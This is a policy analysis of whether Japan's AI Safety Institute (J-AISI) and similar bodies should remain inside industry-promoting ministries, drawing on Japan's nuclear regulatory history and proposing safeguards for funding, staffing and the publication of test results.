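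South Korea's system therefore already resembles the version of Japan's proposed reform that would give the powers to METI. Because the fines are small, the minister's powers are less dangerous to companies than NISA's were to utilities, and less useful to the public. So far the institute has concentrated on research, guidance and joint tests with other countries. Japan's Cabinet Office groups it with the Canadian and Singaporean institutes as bodies that work mainly through practical guidance and the research community. Such work seldom forces a ministry to choose between a national company's interests and a safety warning.

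| | UK institute | US centre | EU AI Office | South Korean institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the host promotes | Technology industry and AI adoption until July 2026; since then AI in the public sector | American business and the spread of American AI | European AI and digital industry | Korean AI industry, including national models |
| Who controls the head's job | Government, with no fixed term in law | Commerce Department, with White House involvement | European Commission | ETRI, under the science ministry |
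| Staff and money | Over 200 staff; roughly $80 million a year | About 30 staff in 2024; $10 million a year | About 140 staff planned; Commission budget | About 30 staff planned; mostly public research funds |
| Legal basis | No law of its own | No law of its own; draft bill in June 2026 | Commission decision and AI Act | AI Basic Act, which lets the minister operate it |
| Power over companies | None | None | Commission can demand information, restrict models and impose fines | None; the minister can investigate and give orders |
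| Who decides on publication | Institute in practice, with no legal guarantee | White House officials halted reports on model reviews in June 2026 | Commission, within confidentiality rules | Institute and ETRI, with no known guarantee |
| Most telling event | Published the December 2026 report on OpenAI's models | Lost two directors in three months and kept publishing on Chinese models | Gained enforcement powers in August 2026 | Minister gained power to order safety measures in January 2026 |

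## The case for keeping an AI safety body inside such a ministry

Governments that put an AI safety body in an industry or technology ministry have rarely defended the choice at length. They give their reasons piecemeal, mostly in plans for expanding the body. Together these reasons make a serious case, and someone who accepts all the Fukushima inquiries' findings about NISA could still agree with much of it.

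### A body with no licences to refuse

Japan's utilities spent decades lobbying their regulators because a regulator could keep a reactor shut. J-AISI and the British and American bodies cannot keep any product off the market. At worst they can publish a bad result, so companies have much less reason to court their officials, and the host ministry has less reason to pressure them. Protecting a body's independence also has drawbacks, since a fixed term makes a poor director hard to replace and a ban on returning to a ministry deters some good applicants. For a body that only gives advice, a government might reasonably decide that these drawbacks outweigh the benefit.

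The argument is weaker if other people act on the advice, and they have begun to. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued advice to other organisations in response to the institute's December 2026 report on OpenAI's models. In Japan, the Cabinet Office wants J-AISI to supply technical information that would help keep high-risk AI products out of circulation. It also wants to have a certification scheme by about the 2028 financial year, with J-AISI contributing. A hospital that bought only certified systems would treat a failed test much like a refused licence, which would give developers a strong reason to lobby the testers.

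An evaluator can also gain powers later while staying in the same ministry, much as MITI gained the power to license reactors when it was already developing nuclear power. Japan's planned AI bill could do the same by basing orders to companies on the findings of J-AISI, which is under METI. Moving J-AISI would probably be harder after that, because METI would have more to lose.

### Access that companies can refuse

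An AI institute has to ask developers for their models, and a developer that sees it as an adversary can hand one over the day before release, or not at all. A ministry on good terms with the industry is better placed to ask. Britain's experience seems to support this, since its institute obtained what the Cabinet Office calls privileged access to the leading models while it was in the technology department. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party wants developers around the world to commission J-AISI to test their models before launch.

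A company that commissions a test can choose its tester. If J-AISI is stricter than another country's institute, a developer can go to the other one, and J-AISI's staff will know that. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid for ratings of their own products and could choose among agencies. An institute that depends on invitations could likewise make its tests more lenient, even without pressure from METI.

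Without a legal right to test models, an independent institute would depend on the companies for access just as much as one inside a ministry, and it might have less of their goodwill. The argument for keeping the institute in its ministry is therefore sound for now, but it would be much weaker if the institute gained that right.

Some evidence also suggests that companies do not insist on dealing with an industry ministry. The British institute published its tests of OpenAI's models five months after moving to the Cabinet Office. The most serious known interruption of its access, which lasted 17 days in September 2026, followed a request from the White House. Good relations between British officials and the companies did not prevent it.

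### Money, pay and political weight

The Liberal Democratic Party proposes to strengthen J-AISI by tying it to more ministries, through secondments and joint oversight by the Cabinet Office. A separate commission of thirty people would have to compete for its budget every year with ministries that have thousands of staff. The NRA started larger because it inherited NISA's staff, and the Diet created it soon after the Fukushima disaster had shown the need to spend on nuclear safety.

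Belonging to a ministry does not guarantee funding. When the British, American and Japanese institutes were all in ministries that promoted AI, the British one had far more money than the other two. The difference probably had more to do with how much each country's leaders cared about AI safety.

J-AISI's legal form, more than its host, determines whether it can pay more than civil service salaries, as the party wants. In 2023 a Liberal Democratic Party committee suggested turning the NRA's secretariat into a different type of agency, partly so that it could offer staff better conditions. The Diet could allow an independent AI body to do the same.

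A ministry with political weight also has political interests. On 19 December 2025, when Takaichi ordered the expansion of J-AISI, she also promised to invest over 1 trillion yen in AI and told ministers to give more than 100,000 officials access to Gennai, the government's own AI service, from May 2026. If J-AISI then discovered that a model used in Gennai leaked confidential papers, ministers would have to explain why they had bought it for their own staff while urging everyone else to use more AI. METI was not in this position with nuclear power, because it had a strong interest in the industry but did not run the reactors itself.

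This interest is a good reason to distrust reassuring results from a government's own testers, but the whole cabinet shares it, so it gives little reason to prefer the Cabinet Office to METI.

### Where the knowledge of AI is

The people who understand advanced models best work for the companies that build them. The government officials who deal with those companies every day are usually in the industry or technology ministry. A safety body cut off from both groups might test for the wrong dangers.

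In Carrigan's model, combining missions can help when the work needs coordination. This is a stronger argument for keeping an AI safety body inside a ministry that promotes the industry than for keeping a nuclear regulator there. Unlike a nuclear inspector, a tester at J-AISI would benefit from what METI's other officials know, such as what the developers they support are training.

Rules that keep officials apart from the industry could also worsen the shortage of experts. In July 2026 the Japan Innovation Party asked the government to reconsider the limits on which jobs NRA officials can take after they leave, because the limits made recruitment harder. The party would keep restrictions on senior officials, according to JAIF, the nuclear industry's association. AI researchers generally have better-paid alternatives than nuclear engineers, so similar limits would probably deter more of them.

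NISA's experience shows the danger of relying on the industry for expertise. Before the accident, inspectors from JNES, its technical support organisation, used a checklist almost identical to one the utilities had drawn up at JNES's request. Many JNES employees had worked for utilities or reactor builders. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation concludes that the utilities could omit items they did not want inspected.

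The NRA later sent staff to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission for training, and a senior TEPCO official acknowledged that its inspectors had become more competent. J-AISI could similarly learn from the British institute. A separate body could also hire researchers from AI developers, as the British institute has. An AI safety body needs to be close to researchers, but it does not have to go through METI to reach them.

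### How long the NRA's reviews took and what they cost

A regulator that answers to no minister has nobody to tell it to hurry, and critics of the NRA think its reviews are slow as a result. Under the stricter standards that took effect in July 2013, a reactor could not restart until the NRA had approved changes to its basic design. Companies applied for approval for 25 existing reactors. By March 2026 the NRA had approved 18 and refused one, according to JAIF's *Current Status of Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2026).

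Going by the dates in JAIF's list, the 18 approvals took between 13 months and 12 years, with an average of 3.6 years. This average understates the typical applicant's wait because it leaves out the six reactors that were still waiting, two of them since July 2013.

| Reactor | Application | Approval | Length of review | Return to commercial operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takahama 1 | March 2015 | April 2016 | 1 year 1 month | August 2023 |
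| Sendai 1 | July 2013 | September 2014 | 1 year 2 months | September 2015 |
| Genkai 3 | July 2013 | January 2017 | 3 years 6 months | May 2018 |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 | September 2013 | December 2017 | 4 years 3 months | April 2026 |
| Shimane 2 | December 2013 | September 2021 | 7 years 9 months | January 2025 |
| Tomari 3 | July 2013 | July 2025 | 12 years | Not yet |

After this approval, the company still needs the NRA to accept its detailed construction plan and operating rules. It also has to finish the building work and, in practice, get local governments' consent. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, these steps took over eight years, about twice as long as the main review. A later JAIF list shows that the NRA did not approve the detailed plan until September 2024, so local politics explains only part of the wait.

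The safety work has also cost far more than the companies expected. Japan Today (2023) reported that in January 2023 eleven power companies put the total for 15 plants at 6.09 trillion yen, up from initial estimates of 2.73 trillion. The total covers past and planned spending, but some companies had not yet included their anti-terrorism facilities. At Onagawa 2, the safety work cost 710 billion yen, more than twice as much as building the reactor.

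### Excess or overdue rigour

In 2023 the Liberal Democratic Party committee thought the NRA's reviews might be taking so long partly because the commissioners examined technical details themselves. It wanted them to leave the drafting to staff and make only the final ruling, as it said their American counterparts do. It also wanted the NRA to adopt efficiency as a principle and to review a plant's ground and equipment at the same time. The committee claimed that keeping a reactor shut could hold back improvements in safety.

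The Japan Innovation Party proposed certifying a site's earthquake, tsunami and volcano risks separately, before the rest of the review. It sent the proposal to METI's minister, who has no authority over the NRA. Britain has seen similar complaints, and in the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers accepted a review's finding that nuclear regulation there had become overly cautious and too slow. Both countries' governments want more nuclear power, which gives them a reason to find regulators slow, but they could still be right.

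The NRA's secretariat said of the Tomari 3 review that progress also depends on how well the operator prepares. Much of the delay there came from checking that the site had no active faults (JAIF, 2025), the kind of question that Japanese regulators had not examined closely enough before 2011. At Tsuruga, the NRA halted its review again in April 2023 because the company kept submitting documents with errors. The NRA considered making the company withdraw, but decided that starting again would only add to its own work (The Japan Times, 2023).

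The dates also suggest that the NRA was slower with one type of reactor. It took more than four years to approve each of the five boiling-water reactors it has approved, but less than four years for 12 of the 13 approved pressurised-water reactors, the other main type. Fukushima Daiichi had boiling-water reactors, so the NRA may have been stricter with the design that had failed, although the sites and the companies differed too.

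Both sides can cite the Hamaoka fraud. Chubu Electric applied to restart reactor 4 in February 2014, and a review of average length would have ended in late 2017. By then the company had been falsifying earthquake data for about five years, and the first whistleblower did not warn its managers until 2019, according to World Nuclear News. If the NRA had worked faster, it might well have approved the reactor on false data. But the long review did not uncover the fraud; the NRA learned of it from a whistleblower's tip and suspended the review in December 2025.

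Chubu's managers harshly reprimanded the team responsible for the application because the review was taking so long, and this may have pushed staff towards misconduct, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear reactors* (2026). The fraud began by 2012, before the company applied, so the slow review cannot have started it, but may have helped to keep it going. In December 2026 the NRA's secretariat reportedly gave the case the most serious of its four ratings, according to Xinhua.

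Slow reviews can also delay safety work. Operators originally had until July 2018 to build their anti-terrorism facilities. Sakagami (2026), of a citizens' group that monitors the NRA, recounts that the regulator changed the rule in 2017 to give operators five years from the approval of a reactor's construction plan, partly because reviews were taking so long. In April 2026 the NRA agreed to a plan to count the five years from the start of operation instead, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Eases Rule on N-Plant Antiterror Facility Deadline* (2026). The NRA's secretariat put the final text to the commissioners in August. The change is defensible because a closed reactor is less dangerous than a running one, but a reactor could now run for five years without the facility.

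The NRA could also move fast. In October 2022 its commissioners accepted METI's approach to longer reactor lifetimes one week after asking to hear about it, according to a CNIC timeline, though their secretariat had already discussed it privately with METI.

None of this shows that independence made the reviews slow. The NRA was applying new standards to old plants, many on difficult ground, and a regulator inside METI would have needed just as long to do the same work properly. The Nuclear Safety Commission was also outside METI, and it was slow and lenient. The reviews were expensive for the utilities mainly because a reactor had to stay shut until the NRA approved it. An evaluator cannot block a product, so a slow one would publish its results too late to be useful but would not delay any releases.

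### How reactors differ from AI models

NISA regulated Japanese companies, whereas most leading AI developers are American, so METI has less reason to protect OpenAI than it had to protect TEPCO. This makes NISA a less worrying precedent for Japan and Britain, but not for the United States, and the argument does not apply to the Japanese models that METI helps to fund. A ministry that wants domestic models to succeed might even welcome harsh findings about foreign ones, a problem that did not arise at NISA because it had no foreign reactor operators to regulate.

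Institutes in several countries can test the same AI model, but no foreign regulator could order an inspection of the generators at Fukushima Daiichi. If J-AISI passed a model in which the British institute found a serious danger, people would notice. A captured AI evaluator is therefore less dangerous than a captured nuclear regulator, as long as other institutes can test the model. A Japanese system that only J-AISI had tested would not have this check.

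AI companies replace their products every few months, so a 3.6-year review would end long after most customers had moved on. This favours an institute that can decide quickly and contact companies directly. But the same pace also makes it easier for a ministry to interfere. It could make a test result nearly worthless by holding it back for a few weeks, whereas NISA let the earthquake checks run late for years. Mistakes can also be harder to undo, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its files, whereas the NRA can shut a reactor that it should not have approved.

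AI also has few settled safety standards, so an independent regulator might have little to enforce, or might make arbitrary demands instead, like the NRA inspectors who wanted fire engines chained down. That is a fair reason not to rush into creating one. But for an evaluator, the lack of standards also increases the risk of being housed in such a ministry. NISA had guidelines and deadlines, so investigators could later show what it had failed to enforce. When there is no agreed test, whoever chooses one strongly influences the result, and it is hard to tell a weak choice from an honest one.

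### Observations that would favour each side

Much of the disagreement is about facts that governments could collect. The table lists observations that would strengthen one side or the other.

| Issue | For staying in the ministry | For moving out |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Developers share less after a body leaves | Developers share as much as before |
| Unwelcome results | The body promptly publishes a serious fault in a product its host funds or uses | The host delays or softens such a result, or the body never tests such products |
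| The same model tested in two countries | Bodies inside and outside promoting ministries find the same dangers | The body inside repeatedly reports fewer |
| Staff and money | Separate bodies shrink or cannot recruit | Separate bodies grow as fast as those in ministries |
| Speed | Separate bodies report after the product has become outdated | Separate bodies report just as quickly |

The absence of a scandal would not be evidence for either side. NISA had few public quarrels with METI before 2011, and outsiders learned how NISA had worked only after investigators obtained its documents.

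Britain's reorganisation is the closest thing so far to a test of whether moving a safety body reduces its access to AI companies, and OpenAI, at least, kept cooperating. But the Cabinet Office also promotes AI, and a company might behave differently towards a body with no stake in the industry's growth.

The American centre has stopped publishing about American models, which is a reason to move it out of the Commerce Department if it is to report unwelcome results. But the White House told it to stop, so moving it would not necessarily have prevented this.

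Comparing results from two countries would be the most informative test and one of the cheapest. Members of the international network already run joint tests. For this comparison, they would have to test the same model separately and commit to publishing their results before seeing anyone else's.

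## Which nuclear safeguards could be applied to AI safety bodies

The Diet designed the NRA's safeguards for a body that can keep a reactor shut, whereas J-AISI is small and can only advise. Some of the safeguards would not help J-AISI, and at least one would prevent it from filling its posts. Others would help immediately, and several of those need no new law.

The table judges each safeguard for J-AISI as an evaluator inside IPA.

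| NRA safeguard | For J-AISI | Reason | Legal step in Japan | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission decides in its own name | With changes | J-AISI issues findings, not licences | New law | Separate administration |
| Fixed terms, few grounds for dismissal | With changes | One director needs protection, not five commissioners | Change to IPA's law | Poor director harder to replace |
| Diet consent to appointments | Unsuitable for now | Too heavy for the head of a small office | New law | Vacancies during political disputes |
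| Bars on industry ties and outside work | With changes | Many experts come from developers | IPA rule | Fewer candidates |
| No-return rule | With changes | Almost every ministry promotes AI | Agreement among ministries, or a law | Fewer secondments |
| Safety as the only mission | As it stands | Testing does not need a growth goal | New statement of purpose | Less support from ministries |
| Separate accounts | With changes | The NRA's version guarantees no minimum | Law creating a fund or levy | Less freedom to move money |
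| In-house engineers | As it stands | J-AISI depends on contractors | Budget and approval of higher pay | Salaries and computing power |
| Backfitting | Unsuitable | J-AISI cannot order repairs | AI Act revision, for whoever gives orders | Repairs to released models |
| Power to investigate accidents | With changes | The evidence is mostly data | AI Act revision | Protecting trade secrets |
| Published minutes | With changes | Tests before release involve secrets | IPA rule | Clerical work |
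| Right to be consulted | As it stands | Ministers hear of risks before spending | AI Act revision or cabinet decision | Short delays |
| Annual report to the Diet | As it stands | J-AISI already writes a yearly report | None if voluntary | Very little |

Making safety J-AISI's only mission would be the easiest of these changes, because J-AISI has no founding law and the government can drop the growth goal by rewriting a planning document. METI and the Cabinet Office already help companies adopt AI and could keep doing so without J-AISI. But ministries might lose interest in funding J-AISI, since they expanded it partly to raise investment.

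The NRA's right to be consulted comes from another body's law, the *Act for Establishment of the Japan Atomic Energy Commission* (1955), which requires the commission that plans nuclear development to ask for the NRA's opinion before deciding anything related to safety. A similar rule for AI could require METI to consult J-AISI before funding a model, and the Digital Agency to consult it before giving one to government staff. Ministers could ignore the advice, but they would have to explain themselves if the model later failed. J-AISI would need enough notice to run some tests, perhaps a month.

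After a nuclear accident, the Nuclear Regulation Authority can enter the site, question people and order a company to preserve evidence. After an AI incident, the most important evidence is often the record of what users asked and how the system responded, which a company can delete quickly. Ordering the company to keep those records would therefore be more urgent than inspecting its offices.

Employees of AI developers would need protection too, since the NRA learned of the Hamaoka fraud from a whistleblower. Japan's whistleblower law covers only breaches that can lead to criminal or administrative penalties. Japan's current AI Act has no penalties, so an engineer who reported an unsafe model might have no protection unless the company had also broken another law.

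### Staff who expect to go back

The NRA's no-return rule is workable because only a few government organisations promote nuclear power. For AI, the same wording would cover most of the government. The Cabinet Office's summary of the AI Act notes that every minister belongs to the AI headquarters. The health, education and transport ministries also encourage AI in their own fields, so an official on loan from the health ministry could never return to it.

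For J-AISI's 13 planned secondments, the Cabinet Office asked for fairly junior officials, with most of their careers ahead of them. With postings of one to two years, J-AISI would need 7 to 13 replacements a year. Hardly anyone would give up a ministry career for a short posting to an institute without a permanent budget.

A cooling-off period would let officials return to METI but keep them out of jobs promoting AI for, say, two years. METI is large enough to place them in trade policy or product safety instead. Officials would accept this because they would give up little, but for the same reason it would not change their incentives much. At METI's usual pace of rotation, the period would last a single posting, and the same personnel office would still decide their promotions.

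A permanent bar limited to promotion offices would be stricter. It could cover METI's AI industry strategy office, the managers of its GENIAC programme and the Cabinet Office's AI policy office. Officials could return to their ministries, but not to the jobs where a harsh test result would be most unwelcome. A ministry could evade the bar by moving promotional work to an office with another name, so someone outside METI would need to update the list of covered offices regularly.

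Permanent hiring is the most reliable solution, because a researcher who never worked for METI has no post there to return to. It is also the most expensive, and the researcher may still hope for a job at an AI developer. J-AISI could require staff to declare job talks with a company and stop testing that company's models while the talks last.

Dividing the posts by task is probably best. Permanent staff would run the tests and hold the three planning and administrative posts, which are close to J-AISI's budget and its dealings with ministries. Secondees would mostly write guidelines for their own fields, where knowing a ministry is useful and the temptation to please METI is small. Anyone from METI would accept the permanent bar on working in promotion offices. Like the NRA, J-AISI would need a transition period while it recruited.

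### Outside jobs and shares

The NRA's chairman and commissioners need the prime minister's permission to do paid work outside the commission. Under this rule, J-AISI's director, Akiko Murakami, would need permission to remain an executive at Sompo. A part-time director is acceptable while J-AISI mostly writes guides. Once it tests products that Sompo or its customers use, the job should be full-time, and the government would have to offer a salary that could attract someone from a large company.

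Past jobs are harder to deal with. If J-AISI applied the three-year exclusion in the government's 2012 guideline for NRA commissioners to all its staff, it would lose many of the people most able to test an advanced model. It could instead apply the exclusion only to its director and bar other recruits from working on their former employers' models for the same period.

Shares need a separate rule because AI companies often pay researchers partly in stock. Someone who left a developer years ago may still hold shares and lose a lot of money if its next model fails a test. J-AISI could ask new staff to sell their shares or stay out of any test that affects their value. But a small institute may have only two or three people who understand biological weapons, so if one of them stayed out, it would sometimes have to borrow a tester from abroad.

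### Publishing without the minister's approval

A rule protecting publication would help J-AISI more than most of the NRA's other safeguards, because J-AISI's findings are its only means of influence. The rule would need exceptions, since a report on how to bypass a model's safeguards could help an attacker, and developers will not share unreleased models if their trade secrets leak.

IPA already handles a similar conflict with ordinary software. Since 2004 it has accepted reports of security flaws, which its partner JPCERT/CC passes to the software's maker. JPCERT/CC and the maker agree on a publication date, normally aiming for around 45 days after first contact. The maker gets time to repair the flaw but has no guarantee that it will stay secret.

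J-AISI could use the same approach, with its director deciding whether to publish. METI and the developer would have a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to correct mistakes in a draft and point out trade secrets or dangerous details. J-AISI would then publish at least a summary naming the model, how serious the fault was and whether the developer had repaired it. The National Cybersecurity Office could ask J-AISI to withhold technical details for longer, but not the summary. If METI asked for a delay, J-AISI would publish that request too.

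IPA could adopt this as an internal rule within weeks, but a law would be safer, because METI's minister appoints IPA's president and could choose one willing to withdraw the rule. J-AISI would also have to write the rule into its agreements with developers, and some might refuse to share their models on those terms. That risk is real as long as testing is voluntary, though the British institute has published unwelcome results about American models and still gets access to new ones.

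### Records of contacts with developers

Private contacts can affect an investigation even when the investigators have no power to punish anyone. In 2005 a train crash in Amagasaki, Japan, killed 107 people. Japan's transport minister disclosed in 2009 that a member of the commission investigating the crash had leaked its draft findings to the railway company's president. The president had asked for changes, and the member argued for some of them at a meeting, but the commission did not adopt them.

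The NRA publishes full minutes, but J-AISI has only thirty people, and its engineers talk to developers too often to do the same. They could leave out calls about software errors and record any contact about what a test will cover, what it found, or when and how J-AISI will publish the result. J-AISI would publish these records once the developer released or abandoned the model.

The rule should also cover ministries. The NRA secretariat's private talks with METI in 2022 exposed this gap in the NRA's practice. A METI official who calls J-AISI about a test of a model the ministry has funded deserves at least as much attention as the model's developer. Officials may be less frank if they know J-AISI is keeping a record, but this is mostly an advantage when the conversation is about a particular test result.

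### Money that METI does not control

The NRA's law offers little worth copying on funding, and J-AISI needs stronger funding protection than the NRA has because J-AISI's largest grant so far was a one-off. The Liberal Democratic Party's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026) puts one METI project, to develop a Japanese model for robots and other machines, at 387.3 billion yen in the 2026 financial year. That is 44 times J-AISI's supplementary budget.

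J-AISI could receive a fixed share of what METI spends on such models. One per cent of METI's spending on this project would be about 3.9 billion yen a year. The sum would be easy to calculate and hard for METI to cut in response to a particular finding. But J-AISI's income would grow whenever METI supported more models, so J-AISI would have a financial interest in the promotion it is supposed to check.

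Fees from developers are another option. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, which have no other regulator to go to. If J-AISI charged for each test, developers could go to a more lenient institute instead. A levy on every provider covered by the revised AI Act would avoid this, as long as a company's payment did not depend on who tested its model. The levy would need a law, and the companies would lobby over the formula.

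A five-year fund for J-AISI, paid for by the Diet, would be simpler. In the same paper, the Liberal Democratic Party proposes a long-term fund for spreading AI through the economy, so it already accepts that annual budgets suit this field badly. The drawback of a fund for J-AISI is that the institute would keep its money for several years even if it did poor work.

### Moving J-AISI to the Cabinet Office

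The Cabinet Office, which looks like the natural alternative to METI, also leads the promotion of AI. In March 2026 a Cabinet Office official gave a talk at a J-AISI event on what the office expected of the institute. The official began with figures showing that 27 per cent of people in Japan used generative AI in 2024, compared with 81 per cent in China, and that Japan's private investment in AI was less than a hundredth of the American level.

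The same offices also pursue both aims. An April paper by the Cabinet Office's AI policy office covers both investment targets and the expansion of J-AISI. In October an expert panel discussed how widely Japan should be using AI by 2030 and set up the group that is revising the AI Act, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026). A J-AISI director who moved to the Cabinet Office would still have a superior who wanted AI to be used more widely.

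The move would have some advantages. METI chooses particular Japanese companies and pays for their models, while the Cabinet Office mostly sets general policy, so a bad result for one company would embarrass the Cabinet Office less. The move would also take J-AISI away from the minister with the most direct conflict of interest. METI's minister, Ryosei Akazawa, is now also the minister for spreading AI through society, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI改革会議の初会合議事録、有識者9人の発言判明 AIエージェントの契約や自治体の費用負担* (2026).

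These advantages may not last. The Liberal Democratic Party wants to at least double the staff of the Cabinet Office's AI policy office and then study gradually merging its work with the Digital Agency's. The Digital Agency runs Gennai, the AI service for government employees, so J-AISI's new host could end up defending a product that J-AISI had to test.

There is also an argument for having fewer bodies. Makiko Nakamuro, an economist at Keio University, complained at a government meeting in October that one ministry was promoting investment in AI for robots while companies could not get permission to try it out. She wanted a clear lead ministry. Such delays can be pure waste, but they can also happen when separation is working, because one body wants a product and another is not yet satisfied that it is safe.

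### An independent commission

Japan already has an independent commission that regulates some uses of AI, the Personal Information Protection Commission, which enforces the data protection law. It is administratively part of the Cabinet Office but has the same independence as an Article 3 commission. The prime minister appoints its chair and eight members to five-year terms with the Diet's consent. It can demand information, inspect premises and give orders. Defying an order carries the same maximum fine and prison term as those reported for the AI bill.

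The commission has investigated a project that the government was promoting heavily. In 2023 it emerged that some people's bank accounts for public payments had been registered under other people's national ID numbers. The Digital Agency ran the system, and ministers were urging everyone to get an ID card. The commission inspected the agency in July and issued formal guidance to it in September. In June it had also warned OpenAI not to collect sensitive personal data without consent.

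Guidance and warnings are mild measures, so these cases do not prove that the commission would stop a project the prime minister wanted. But they are evidence that a body attached to the Cabinet Office can publicly criticise the government's own technology, and better evidence than anything J-AISI has produced. They also suggest that a body's legal form matters more than which part of government hosts it.

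The data protection commission's independence has limits that an AI commission would share. Ministries lend it many of its officials. The data protection law requires it to consider both people's rights and the usefulness of personal data to new industries, so it has an economic goal too. A commission also has to apply whatever law the Diet passes, even if it can resist a minister. In May 2026 the Diet was debating a revision of the data protection law, and the Liberal Democratic Party wanted the government to use it as fully as possible to make private data available for AI.

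A new AI commission would need its own law, members acceptable to both houses, and staff for budgets, personnel and legal work. It could be small. The data protection commission's predecessor began in 2014 with a few dozen staff, and three commissioners might be enough for AI. The expense would still be hard to justify if the commission only approved guides for companies.

The Japan Transport Safety Board is a model that would require less reorganization. It is an Article 3 commission inside the transport ministry, which also supports airlines and railways. The government created it in 2008 to replace the commission that had investigated the Amagasaki crash. The board investigates accidents, publishes its findings and recommends improvements, but it cannot order an airline to change anything. An AI body of this kind could stay in METI and remain an evaluator. METI's minister could not decide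 what it published, although its funding would still come through METI.

### One body to test and another to give orders

If the Diet gives the state power over developers, it could leave testing to J-AISI and let a separate commission issue orders. Developers might speak more freely to testers who cannot punish them. J-AISI could also stay in IPA and avoid the delay of moving while it tries to double its staff.

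The 2012 nuclear reform ended a similar division between NISA and the engineers at JNES, which is a reason to be cautious about an AI commission with no testers. Such a commission would have to trust J-AISI, and METI could weaken the commission indirectly by cutting J-AISI's computing budget or steering J-AISI towards easier tests.

The split could work if the commission had a few engineers of its own and the right to demand a particular test. If J-AISI reported a serious fault, the commission should also have to order a repair within two weeks or publish its reasons for not doing so. Otherwise each body could blame the other for a danger that both knew about.

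The Personal Information Protection Commission could issue the orders at lower cost than a new commission, since it already has inspectors and lawyers. But its staff's expertise is in personal data, and the planned AI rules concern cyberattacks, weapons and systems that behave unexpectedly, so it would depend on J-AISI for almost all its technical judgement.

### Published proposals for AI regulators

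Most proposals for an independent AI regulator come from the United States and Britain, and they differ in what they mean by independent. The legal scholar Matthew Scherer made one of the earliest in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). He wanted an agency of specialists, insulated from electoral politics, to certify AI systems as safe. Companies could still sell uncertified systems but would face much stricter liability for any harm. The threat of stricter liability would give developers a reason to cooperate without a licensing system, but it relies on courts being able to trace the harm to the product.

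In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Andrew Tutt proposed that the most dangerous algorithms should need approval before sale. His model was the US Food and Drug Administration, which has strong powers but is part of the health department. His proposal therefore dealt more with a regulator's powers than with who should control it.

In September 2023 the American senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published an outline for an independent body that would license and audit developers of advanced general-purpose models. They wanted strict conflict-of-interest rules for its staff because they feared people would move back and forth between the body and the companies. Those rules address capture by the industry, but the senators left open how to protect the body from the president.

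Other senators, including Mitt Romney, introduced a bill in December 2024 to create a safety review office inside the Commerce Department, which promotes the industry. The office would have had more power than the department's existing AI institute but would have reported to the same superior, an arrangement close to the one Japan had with NISA.

In Britain, Lord Holmes of Richmond introduced a bill in the House of Lords in November 2023, and again in March 2025, to create an AI Authority. It would mainly look for gaps between existing regulators and check that they were dealing with AI. Ministers would set it up by regulation as a separate body, but it would have to consider whether the rules supported innovation, so it would still be partly concerned with promoting the industry.

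Japanese proposals have focused on government powers. A draft law that a Liberal Democratic Party team published in 2024 would have required developers of the most important models to report to the state and penalized those that did not. The party's May 2026 paper asked for penalties to back up government inquiries but left enforcement with the Cabinet Office. In October George Shishido, who chairs the group revising the AI Act, called for a government system that could assess AI and publish its conclusions quickly, using information from developers and reports required by law. His proposal does not settle who could stop publication.

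### Hypothetical case: a fault in a model METI funded

In a hypothetical case set in 2027, a Japanese company is three weeks from releasing a general-purpose model developed with METI funding. J-AISI tests the model and finds that a simple trick bypasses its safeguards, after which the model gives accurate help with breaking into hospital networks. The repair would take two months. METI's real project aims to match the world's leading models on an index of general performance by 2027, so its officials would have a reason to dislike the delay.

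| | Present arrangement | Shared with the Cabinet Office | Independent commission with legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of the fault | J-AISI, IPA, the developer and probably METI | The same, plus the Cabinet Office | The commission and the developer, then any ministry it informs |
| Who can delay publication | IPA's president, METI informally, the developer through its agreement | The same, plus the Cabinet Office | The commissioners, or a court |
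| Who can act | The developer voluntarily; METI through its funding | The same, plus advice from the Cabinet Office | The commission, by ordering a repair |

Under the present arrangement, METI could ask for further tests without ordering anyone to hide anything. The request might be reasonable, but if a repeat test took a month, its results would come after the launch. The April plan for J-AISI offers some protection because it includes sharing information on AI incidents with the National Cybersecurity Office, the defence ministry and METI, so someone outside METI might raise the alarm. But a fault found in a laboratory, before anyone has used the product, may not count as an incident.

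The Cabinet Office could do little even if it knew about the problem. 日本時事新聞 reported in November that a member of the group revising the AI Act pointed out that Article 16 assumes someone's rights have already been violated, and asked whether the state could demand a report when harm was only likely. METI has a stronger tool than any regulator in this case because it could stop paying the company until the company repaired the model, but the conflict of interest puts in doubt whether it would.

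Sharing oversight of J-AISI with the Cabinet Office would make it harder for METI to keep the fault quiet, but it would give nobody new powers. It could also delay publication if both ministries had to agree first. If they disagreed, the director would have to choose between two superiors who both wanted the launch to succeed.

If the Diet revised the AI Act to let a commission act before harm occurred, the commission could order the company to repair the model before release. It would normally have to hear the company's side first, although Japanese law allows exceptions in emergencies. METI could still press its case through officials it had lent to the commission, but it could not lawfully stop the order. Much of the difference would come from the new powers, since the Cabinet Office could also give the order if it had them.

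The proposed publication rule would help even if Japan did not create a commission or move J-AISI to a new host. METI and the developer would have two weeks to comment on J-AISI's draft, and J-AISI would publish a summary a week before the model's launch. The developer could still release the model, but hospitals would have a warning and METI would have to defend its funding in public.

J-AISI could also issue a mistaken warning, which might ruin a small Japanese developer, so METI would be right to demand a check. The British institute could repeat the test within days if the developer agreed to share the model, and neither METI nor the Cabinet Office would control the result.
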